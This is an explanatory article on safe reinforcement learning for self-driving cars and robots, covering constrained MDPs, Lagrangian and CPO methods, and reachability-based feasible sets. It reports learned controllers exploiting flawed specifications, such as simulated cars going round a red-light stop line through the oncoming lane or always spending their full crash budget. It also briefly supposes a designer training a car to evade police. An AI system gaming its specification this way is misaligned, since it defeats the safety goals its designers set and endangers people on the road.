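# Safe reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and other physical systems: how it prevents crashes and whether it can be misused

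## Learning by trial and error in systems that can cause injury

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for controllers that learn by trial and error and must avoid certain situations, such as a collision, a fall or an overloaded power line. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to score higher. Safe RL adds limits on how the controller may reach a high score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies with a high expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total score it collects over time.

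### A car that learns to merge

When a self-driving car joins moving traffic from a slip road, its controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, several times a second. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the state consists mainly of the positions, speeds and headings of the car and four neighbouring vehicles. The controller then chooses an action. In that paper it has five options: speed up, hold speed, slow down, move one lane left or move one lane right. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

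The designer also writes a formula that turns each moment of driving into a single number, the reward. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of on-ramp merging, a car loses 1 point for a collision. It also loses points whenever it comes within 1.2 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, from about 0.3 at 1.2 seconds to nearly 1 just before impact.

A merge takes many actions, and a bad one may do its damage only seconds later. RL therefore scores whole sequences of actions. The return is the sum of all the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of a crash now. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

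$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_1 is the reward at the next, and so on. E stands for the average over all possible chance events and actions by other drivers. Because J is an average, a policy can have an excellent J and still crash now and then.

The controller learns which actions bring high reward by trying them. At first it acts more or less at random. Many algorithms keep some randomness later as well, since a policy that never tries anything new cannot discover anything better. Trying new actions in this way is called exploration, and it takes an enormous amount of driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two networks on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. One went through 57 years' worth of driving and the other through 630,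 each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

### Why a mistake on the road differs from a mistake in a game

A simulated car can crash repeatedly, and each crash uses up only computing time. A real car is a cyber-physical system, in which software runs a physical process through sensors and actuators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition in its glossary entry *cyber-physical systems*. Another NIST entry, *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists traffic management, manufacturing, health care, defence and energy supply among the areas that use such systems.

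*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasts an Atari video game, where the worst outcome of a foolish experiment is a lost score, with a robot helicopter, which may fly into the ground. Damage of this kind is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that the standard guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo every mistake. A helicopter cannot undo its crash, and the paper says that most physical systems "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place". A mistake may also harm someone else. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of practice environments for safe RL, it gave the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random in its first hours of training while people work nearby.

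These works belong to a field that took shape in the 2010s under the name of safe exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only policies that keep open, with a chosen probability, a way back to the starting point. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei rejected reversibility as a general test of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They wanted researchers to settle on explicit constraints instead, and most of the field has since done so because of the problems that arise when a designer relies on the reward alone.

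### The trouble with a crash penalty

The obvious way to stop the merging car from crashing is to deduct points for a crash. Suppose the car has three options, with invented figures for each. It can force its way in at once, which earns 1 point and causes a crash 5% of the time. It can wait for a proper gap, which earns 0.8 points because of the lost time and causes a crash 0.1% of the time. Or it can stay on the slip road for ever, which earns no points and never causes a crash. The expected score is the points earned minus the crash probability times the penalty.

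| Penalty for a crash | Force a way in | Wait for a gap | Never move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −49 | −0.20 | 0 |

A penalty of 2 produces a reckless driver, a penalty of 1,000 produces a car that never moves, and anything between about 4 and 800 produces the patient driver. This range is known only because the example supplies the crash rates, which nobody knows before training. The rates also change during training. A beginner that crashes in 20 of every 100 attempts, whatever it tries, can expect at best 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 from merging and 0 from standing still. So even the sensible penalty of 10 may leave the car parked, because the controller stops trying before it has become good enough for driving to score higher than standing still.

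Published work shows both failures. *Z-Merge* includes a separate "deadlock" penalty to keep cars from sitting still at the end of the acceleration lane. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked reward functions from earlier driving research and found that the opposite error, penalising crashes too little, was more common. Nine of the functions could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. The paper also calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average under each function for driving to score higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving would score higher for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American teenager.

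Newer reward weights can have the same property. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which it may carry on. A car that hits one other vehicle and then arrives therefore scores 0.25 points more than a car that never sets out. A trip without a collision scores the full point, so the highest-scoring policy is still a safe one, but the weights matter when the car has to choose between safety and progress.

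Knox and colleagues discuss the natural argument for lenient penalties, which is that a harsh one would teach the car to stay parked. They accept the risk but think designers can avoid it by starting from a decent policy or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. These methods help with the parked car but not with very rare accidents, for which *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) identified a statistical obstacle. If ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1 and the designer wants the probability of an accident to stay below p, the penalty must be much larger than 1/p. For one accident in a million drives, that means a penalty well above a million. The learner then goes through about a million uneventful drives for each accident, and the penalty for that accident overwhelms everything it has learned. Even with a penalty of exactly one million,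 the return would have a standard deviation of about 1,000, while ordinary returns are no larger than 1.

### Keeping the safety record apart from the reward

According to Ray and colleagues, a designer cannot work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without first running the training. The final rewards in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) are 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. These values rank the outcomes, but nobody can tell from them how often a car trained on them will hit a cyclist.

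The alternative is a constraint cost, a number separate from the reward that records safety violations. For the merging car it could be 1 at any step with contact and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a budget d for the expected total cost, and training looks for the highest reward among the policies that stay within it:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right] \le d$$

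Researchers call a reinforcement learning (RL) problem with safety limits a constrained Markov decision process. OpenAI explained the idea with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer sets the fine and finds out the collision rate afterwards. Constrained RL lets the designer set an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

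In the invented example, leaving discounting aside, a budget of 2 crashes per 1,000 merges excludes the car that forces its way in. The car that waits and the car that never moves both qualify, and the one that waits earns more reward. With a budget of 1 crash per 10,000 merges, only the car that never moves qualifies. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget of zero may ruin performance. A crash budget cannot make a car drive more skilfully, but it lets the designer choose a crash rate that people can debate and measure, whereas a penalty is a number with no meaning outside the training run.

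The designer must still decide which states are unsafe and must be avoided, such as contact with another vehicle. Gu and colleagues trace one version of this idea to earlier work by Hans and colleagues, in which people label the states and a safe agent is one that never reaches a state labelled "unsafe". Labelling only crashes as unsafe would miss other dangerous states. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour ten metres behind a stationary lorry has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Several methods therefore work with the feasible set, the states from which some course of action will keep the agent out of all unsafe states in the future.

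### Safe when, and how often?

The term "safe reinforcement learning" covers methods with safety claims of very different strength. Some are meant to keep violations rare while the controller learns, and others to produce a finished policy that behaves well in use. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of violations during learning with a self-driving car that can learn to avoid posts only by hitting one.

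Training in a simulator avoids the risk of injury during learning. However, Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that a policy that respects its limits in simulation can break them in the real system, perhaps the first time it is switched on. They propose testing each new policy statistically before release, using only data that an older, safe policy has collected in real operation. With a poor simulator, the test needs more data, but the safety guarantee is no weaker.

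The two kinds of safety can also conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats limiting violations during training as a goal that competes directly with learning a good final policy, including a safe one. An action may look dangerous only because the controller has little experience of it, and a controller that always avoids such actions never learns when one of them is safer. This is why Ray and colleagues want researchers to report the average cost over all of training alongside the finished policy's score.

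A low average rate of violations is a much weaker guarantee than no violations. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast limits on expected cost with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. For a car, an instantaneous constraint might require that the distance to the nearest obstacle never fall below a set margin. For a robot arm, it might cap the torque at each joint, because exceeding the cap even once can wreck the hardware.

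An expected-cost budget of one crash per 1,000 merges permits 100 crashes a day in a fleet that merges 100,000 times a day. It also permits crashes to be concentrated in particular conditions. If it rains one day in ten, a car that never crashes in the dry but crashes once in every 100 merges in the rain meets the same budget. Yan and colleagues add that limits on expected cost can still allow violations early in training, or when traffic differs from what the controller has seen. The stricter rule is harder to learn, and engineers often enforce it with a separate component that checks the controller's actions.

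### Who decides what counts as unsafe

All these methods take the designer's list of unsafe states as given. They assign a cost of 1 to any state on the list, and training lowers the expected total cost regardless of what those states are. Even well-meaning designers get the list wrong. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had gone round it through the oncoming lane. Ray and colleagues respond to the general objection that badly designed constraints can still produce unsafe agents by saying that a system can learn its costs from human judgements, but then whoever supplies the judgements decides what counts as unsafe. A malicious designer could label being within reach of a police car as unsafe, and the method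 that trains a car to avoid collisions would then train it to avoid capture, because nothing in the method checks the designer's choice. In principle, safe RL is therefore a dual-use technology, one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the practical question is how much it would help someone trying to escape.

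## Limiting the expected cost of violations

How much safe RL would help an engineer or someone misusing it depends on how well its methods keep a controller within its constraints. The most common methods limit the expected constraint cost. They all start from the same mathematical model but differ in how they search for a policy that stays within that limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

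A Markov decision process is the standard model of an RL problem. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the constraint cost and budget described earlier, and may have several of each. A merging car might have one cost for touching another vehicle and another for leaving the road. If J_Ci(π) stands for the expected discounted total of cost number i under the policy π, and d_i for its budget, the problem is:

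$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

A small CMDP with known probabilities can be solved exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a method, based on work by Eitan Altman in 1999, that solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program. This method doesn't work for a car, because its position and speed vary continuously and nobody knows the probabilities of what other drivers will do. The controller has to learn from trial and error instead, but an ordinary RL algorithm maximizes a single score and has no place for a separate limit on cost.

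### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method gets round this by turning the limit back into a penalty and letting the training process set its size. With one cost, it works on this expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative and acts as the price of a violation. For any fixed λ, an ordinary RL algorithm can look for the best policy by using the reward minus λ times the cost at every step. Training repeats three steps:

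1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average reward and average constraint cost.
2. Change the policy slightly so as to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is over the budget, and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the budget.

The usual rule for the last step is λ ← max(0, λ + α(estimated cost − d)), where α sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit d is a crash in 5% of episodes and α is 10. A batch with crashes in 20% of episodes raises λ by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and a batch with no crashes lowers it by 0.5.

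Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to teach a simulated car some traffic rules. They wrote the traffic rules in a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid collisions", and a monitor turned each breach into a cost. They trained the car with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. In the CARLA driving simulator, plain PPO had a collision rate of 0.262, and a cost limit of 0.02 reduced it to 0.143. With a looser limit of 0.1, the rate was 0.170, but the car completed 24% of its route on average, compared with 8% under the tighter limit. Even 24% is far from competent driving. These figures come from only three training runs, and the results varied widely between them.

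### Two policies and a crash budget

In an invented example, a cautious policy earns 8 points per episode and never crashes, while a fast policy earns 10 points but crashes in 20% of episodes. If the budget allows crashes in at most 5% of episodes, the method searches for the policy that earns the most points within that limit.

The fast policy exceeds the budget, while the cautious one uses none of it. A car can earn more than the cautious policy does and stay within the budget by choosing between the two at random before each episode. If it chooses the fast policy with probability q, it earns 8 + 2q points on average and crashes with probability 0.2q. To stay within the budget, 0.2q must be at most 0.05, so q can be at most 0.25. The best mixture therefore uses the fast policy in an average of one episode out of four and earns an average of 8.5 points.

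Subtracting λ times the crash probability gives the score that each policy receives during training:

| Multiplier λ | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 |

At a multiplier of 10, the two policies score the same. The multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases as the safety budget is loosened at the optimum. Raising the budget from 5% to 6% would let the car drive fast 30% of the time and earn 8.6 points, a gain of 0.1 points (10 × 0.01).

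No fixed penalty produces the mixture. With any penalty below 10 the car always drives fast, and with any penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture scores 8, so driving fast every time scores as well as driving fast one time in four. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without randomness, but the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, so combining the constraint and the reward into one fixed reward can miss the solution.

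The example also shows that the best policy uses its whole crash budget. As long as taking more risk increases reward, the car will operate at the 5% limit, even though a designer may have expected it to rarely reach that limit. The same happens in the earlier merging example if the car can mix its options. With a budget of 2 crashes per 1,000 merges, the best policy forces its way in about 2 times in 100 and otherwise waits for a gap, because always waiting would use only half the budget. Part of the budget goes unused only when the policy with the highest reward is already below the limit, and then λ falls to zero.

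Controllers built to limit the probability of failure behave the same way. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a standard controller with a delivery requirement occasionally "gives up" on the delivery because failing saves money. It still meets its required probability of success, since that requirement allows some failures.

### Why training swings back and forth

The three training steps do not settle on the mixture by themselves. Suppose λ starts at zero and the learner always switches to whichever policy currently scores higher. It drives fast and crashes in 20% of episodes, so λ rises by 1.5 per batch until it passes 10. The learner then switches to the cautious policy, the crashes stop, and λ falls by 0.5 per batch until it drops below 10 and the learner returns to driving fast. Because λ falls a third as fast as it rises, the car drives cautiously for three batches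 for every batch it drives fast. Averaged over training, it drives fast a quarter of the time, which is the correct mixture. But the policy the designer has when training stops will either always drive fast or always drive cautiously.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. A graph of the average over several runs hid these swings. The standard convergence guarantee covers only the average of all the policies produced during training, and averaging the numbers inside the neural networks does not recover it. To damp the swings, they updated both the policy and the multiplier with twice the current gradient (the direction of improvement) minus the previous one. They proved that the final policy then converges in an idealised version of the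 problem, and that correcting the multiplier alone is not enough in general.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) had already treated the swings as a control problem. The usual rule sets λ by adding up past costs above the limit, so λ always responds late. The paper added one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising, as in an industrial temperature controller.

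Later tests gave mixed results on how much this helps. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) compared six algorithms on tasks built from the video game Doom and found that this version met its budgets most reliably, usually with good rewards. In *Saute RL* (2022), it performed about the same as an ordinary Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. The starting value of λ can matter too. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of connected self-driving vehicles, raising it from 4 to 6 made a Lagrangian controller follow its path less accurately without making it significantly safer. That comparison used a single random seed, so luck may explain part of the difference.

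### Limiting each update

The Lagrangian method allows violations while λ catches up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the budget, including those early in training. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks for the best new policy within a small neighbourhood of the current policy π_k:

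$$\begin{aligned} \pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ & \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \\ \text{subject to}\ & J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d \\ & \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta \end{aligned}$$

A is the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it brings than the current policy's average choice in the same state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The second line requires the new policy's predicted total cost to stay within the budget. The third line measures how differently the new and current policies act, on average, and caps the difference at δ. The cap is necessary because the predictions are based on episodes collected with the current policy, which give little information about a policy that acts very differently.

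In practice, CPO solves a simplified version of this problem, then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the budget. If no step in the neighbourhood can meet the budget, it ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. CPO also uses a multiplier, λ, but recalculates it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't lag behind.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that the cost of the new policy exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The evidence that CPO limits costs therefore comes mainly from the paper's experiments.

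Achiam and colleagues used constrained policy optimization (CPO) and other methods to train simulated robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it on the way. For example, a four-legged robot broke its limit when it learned to run, because its reward for running grew faster than the penalty weight λ. Fixed penalties did even worse. With a penalty of 1, the same robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In most of the tasks, CPO had a safety margin because the cost included the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

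CPO has done less well on harder tasks. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), CPO and its relatives kept their rewards high but became less safe as the robots grew more complex, and Lagrangian methods were safer overall. Neither approach coped with the harder levels of FormulaOne, a task in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026). Five algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, all exceeded a cost budget of 25 while earning almost no reward, and one of the other three reached a cost of 133. These runs used default settings and a million training steps, compared with 500 million in the Doom tasks, so longer training might have helped. Solvers of this kind also exceeded a budget on falls in an experiment described in the section on backup controllers.

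### Why not set the budget to zero?

If a car will use up any crash budget, the budget d could be set to zero, but the learner would then eventually ignore its task, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out. The rule for the multiplier becomes λ ← λ + α × estimated cost. A cost cannot be negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and the penalty eventually dominates.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a beginner earns 3 points per episode and crashes 20% of the time. With α at 10, each batch raises λ by 2, so λ reaches 16 after eight batches. Driving now scores 3 − 0.2 × 16 = −0.2, while standing still scores 0, so the car learns to stand still. The crashes then stop, but λ stays at 16, and the car is stuck in the same way as the beginner in the merging example.

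Experiments show that zero violations is hard to reach and that aiming for it can paralyze the agent. In *AutoCost* (2023), algorithms with a zero budget stayed near zero cost but kept committing violations. CPO reached zero violations only with a budget of −1, which no policy can meet, so every update reduced cost, and its performance dropped sharply. A negative budget made no difference to a Lagrangian version of PPO. Tomilin and colleagues raised a fixed penalty in a task where the player collects health items and avoids poison. The average reward fell from 57 at a penalty of 0.5 to 18 at 1 and 0 at 2. With an adjustable multiplier and a budget above zero, the player first moved at random, then collected many items at a high cost. It then restricted its movements to bring the cost under the budget, and finally learned to collect more items while staying within it. A budget above zero allows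 that last stage because the multiplier can fall once the cost is under the budget.

A car that hardly moves is not necessarily safe. One of the safe RL methods that Zhang and colleagues tested in CARLA drove at close to zero speed but had a higher collision rate (0.173) than their own method, which kept the car moving.

### What an average can and cannot limit

A limit on the average works well when violations are small, when they add up, and when a good day can make up for a bad one. Tyre wear and passenger discomfort from hard braking are examples. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives the example of a building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day. The occupants tolerate the heat, and the temperature comes back down. Such a limit is unsuitable for aeroplane crashes, because no saving in fuel can make up for a crash.

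Collisions are more like the aeroplane than the building, since nineteen uneventful trips do not make up for hitting someone on the twentieth. Tomilin and colleagues are more lenient. They argue that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors make perfect safety unattainable on the road, so designers should reduce unsafe behaviour as far as possible and reserve absolute limits for settings such as nuclear reactors. They are right that a moving car always carries some risk, but a CMDP reduces risk only as far as the budget requires and accepts the rest in exchange for speed.

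An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. In one task in *Saute RL*, where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, CPO had an average safety cost of about 17 per episode, but 10% of its episodes had a cost of at least 53, and 1% had a cost of at least 73. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the controller's observations, so the controller can detect when none is left. This reduced the average cost to 0.22 with a small loss of reward. In the Doom tasks, however, the method exceeded its budget several times.

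A designer can choose the cost so that limiting its average also limits how many episodes go wrong. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that, without discounting, amounts to keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode below p. The chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is then also at most p, because every such episode contains at least one. The method is conservative because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times as much toward the limit as an episode with one. It still allows a share p of episodes to fail, and a reward-seeking policy still has an incentive to use that allowance.

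Rare accidents also make λ hard to adjust, because the method must first estimate the expected cost. If a car crashes once in 1,000 episodes on average and each batch contains 100 episodes, about 90% of batches include no crash. The multiplier drifts down during those batches, then jumps when a crash occurs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, adds that ordinary trials may miss rare failures and recommends additional protection at each step while the system operates.

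### Adding a short-term check

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tried to bring some of that step-by-step attention into training itself. Their long-term constraint is an ordinary CMDP budget b on expected cost. To this they added a short-term constraint, which concerns the next five states of the drive. A neural network, the validation network, learns from recorded driving to give a number B that is positive if any of those states is dangerous under predefined rules, and zero or negative otherwise. Each constraint has its own multiplier:

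$$L = J(\pi) - \lambda_l\,\bigl(C(\pi) - b\bigr) - \lambda_s\,B$$

A plain CMDP penalises the policy for collisions, and the learner must work out which earlier actions led to them. The validation network directly penalises actions that lead into danger within a few steps. Both constraints shape the policy through penalties and do not block actions, so the car can still carry out a dangerous manoeuvre in training or in use.

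Hu and colleagues trained on 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested on 20 others. The roads had three lanes, other traffic averaging 30 km/h, and frequent obstacles from simulated accidents. Each collision or lane departure counted as a cost of 1. They compared their method with eight others, including plain PPO, two Lagrangian methods from the Safety Gym benchmark (PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag), and EPO, which uses a fixed penalty.

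| Method | Drives reaching the destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lag | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lag | 27% | 1.57 |
| EPO | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

PPO-Lag is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learning algorithm with only the long-term budget. Adding the short-term constraint roughly halved the cost and raised the success rate by 28 percentage points. With both constraints, the cost was 1.31, against 1.57 for TRPO-Lag, a small difference compared with the variation between test groups, which was about 1 for both methods. However, TRPO-Lag had this low cost while failing to arrive in nearly three out of four drives.

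The car still averaged more than one collision or lane departure per drive (a cost of 1.31). The paper's table of training settings omits the budget b, so it is hard to judge whether the car stayed within it. In separate tests of 50 drives per scenario, the cost was 0.02 on entry ramps but 0.88 at roundabouts, where collisions clustered at the entrances and exits. EPO had lower costs at roundabouts (0.60) and intersections (0.46), but it completed fewer drives, often because the car left its lane to avoid other vehicles.

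The five-step horizon is also a limitation, and Hu and colleagues propose varying it with the scenario in future work. A fast car may already be unable to stop for an obstacle it will reach on the tenth step, but a check of the next five states would still classify the car as safe. To catch that case, the check would have to determine whether any action from each state can still prevent the collision.

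## Predicting when a violation can no longer be avoided

A car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away and too wide to steer round, the car will hit it whatever the controller does. Even with full braking, it hits the wall after 2.3 seconds at about 6 metres per second. Its constraint cost is 0 at every step before the collision because it hasn't touched anything yet.

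*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the safe set, the states that break no constraint now, and the feasible set, the states from which some policy can avoid all future violations. For a car that is driving towards a wall and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe set contains every state in which the car has not yet touched the wall. The feasible set contains only those in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, which is 8.3 metres at 10 metres per second and 75 metres at 30 metres per second.

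Each policy also has its own feasible set. A policy that never brakes harder than 3 metres per second every second needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car will crash, although a policy that brakes harder could stop in time. Yu and colleagues want the largest feasible set, which is the one the best possible policy achieves. Underestimating this set makes the car more cautious than necessary, while overestimating it lets the car drive into situations it cannot get out of.

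### Computing the feasible set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding this set. It starts with a number h(s) that is positive when the state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. It then gives every state a safety value, which is the worst h that will ever occur if the controller does its best to keep that worst moment mild:

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

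The feasible set is all the states where V is zero or less. For the car, let h be how far the front bumper is past the face of the wall, so h is −30 when the wall is 30 metres away. From there, full braking would stop the bumper 3.3 metres past the face if the wall were not solid, so V is 3.3 and the state is infeasible. From 40 metres away, full braking stops the car 6.7 metres short of the wall, so V is −6.7 and the state is feasible.

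The method can also allow for disturbances such as wind or a slippery road by assuming the worst one always occurs. If a wet road might reduce the braking rate to 4, the car needs a gap of 50 metres. The disturbance can even be another driver who is trying to cause a collision, which turns the problem into a pursuit game.

For the wall, a formula gives V directly, but most systems have no such formula. The usual approach relies on the fact that the worst moment is either now or later, so V must satisfy

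$$V(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows after action a. In continuous time this becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The standard solver divides the range of each state variable into small steps, forming a grid, and calculates V at every grid point.

The grid becomes too large as the number of variables grows. With 100 steps per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. The merging car described earlier observes the positions, speeds and headings of itself and four neighbours. If each position has two coordinates, that makes 20 variables and a grid of 10⁴⁰ points, which no computer could store. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with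 at most six variables.

### Learning it instead

The equation for V resembles the one that ordinary RL uses to estimate future reward, except that it takes a maximum over time instead of a sum. A neural network can therefore learn V from experience, without a grid or equations of motion. After each step, training moves the network's estimate for the current state towards the value that the equation gives.

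The equation has more than one solution, however. If the network starts out rating every state as equally disastrous, both sides of the equation already agree and it never learns otherwise. Researchers remove this ambiguity with a discount factor γ. Most use a version that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

This equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it, but it is no longer exactly the safety value. Because the formula mixes in the present state, a car that cannot avoid a crash gets too low a value while the wall is still far away. With ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, the car 30 metres from the wall gets a value of about −0.25, so it counts as feasible even though it cannot stop in time. With γ at 0.999, the value is about 2.9 and the car is correctly classified as infeasible.

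In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) studied problems in which a system must reach a target while avoiding failures. Their discounted equation can underestimate the set of states from which the system can succeed, but it never includes a state from which the system cannot. Its solution approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. These guarantees apply to an exact solution of the discounted equation, and a neural network only approximates one, so Hsu and colleagues treat the network as an "untrusted oracle" and have a separate component check its actions before the system carries them out.

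Researchers are still working on how to learn these predictions. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, points out that each update passes information about a future violation back by only one step. The car hits the wall 23 steps after the 30-metre mark, so the prediction at that mark takes about 23 rounds of updates to reflect the crash. To speed this up, the paper combines predictions over several different numbers of steps. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) relies on the fact that the safest action is usually an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering lock. The training compares these extreme actions and teaches the policy to copy the best. This gave accurate safety values on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, far more than a grid can handle.

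### One goal inside the feasible set, another outside

A controller that always takes the safest action would never merge into traffic. Yu and colleagues therefore combined the safety value with a reward in reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). From states inside the feasible set, the policy maximises reward while keeping V at or below zero. From states outside it, a violation is certain, so the policy minimises the worst violation instead.

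The constraint applies to every state separately, whereas a CMDP sets one limit on the average, so RCRL replaces the single multiplier λ with a neural network that gives each state its own. The multiplier settles at a finite value in states where some policy can satisfy the constraint, and rises to a preset ceiling in states where none can. At that ceiling, the penalty outweighs any reward. RCRL can therefore find the feasible set during training, without being given it in advance.

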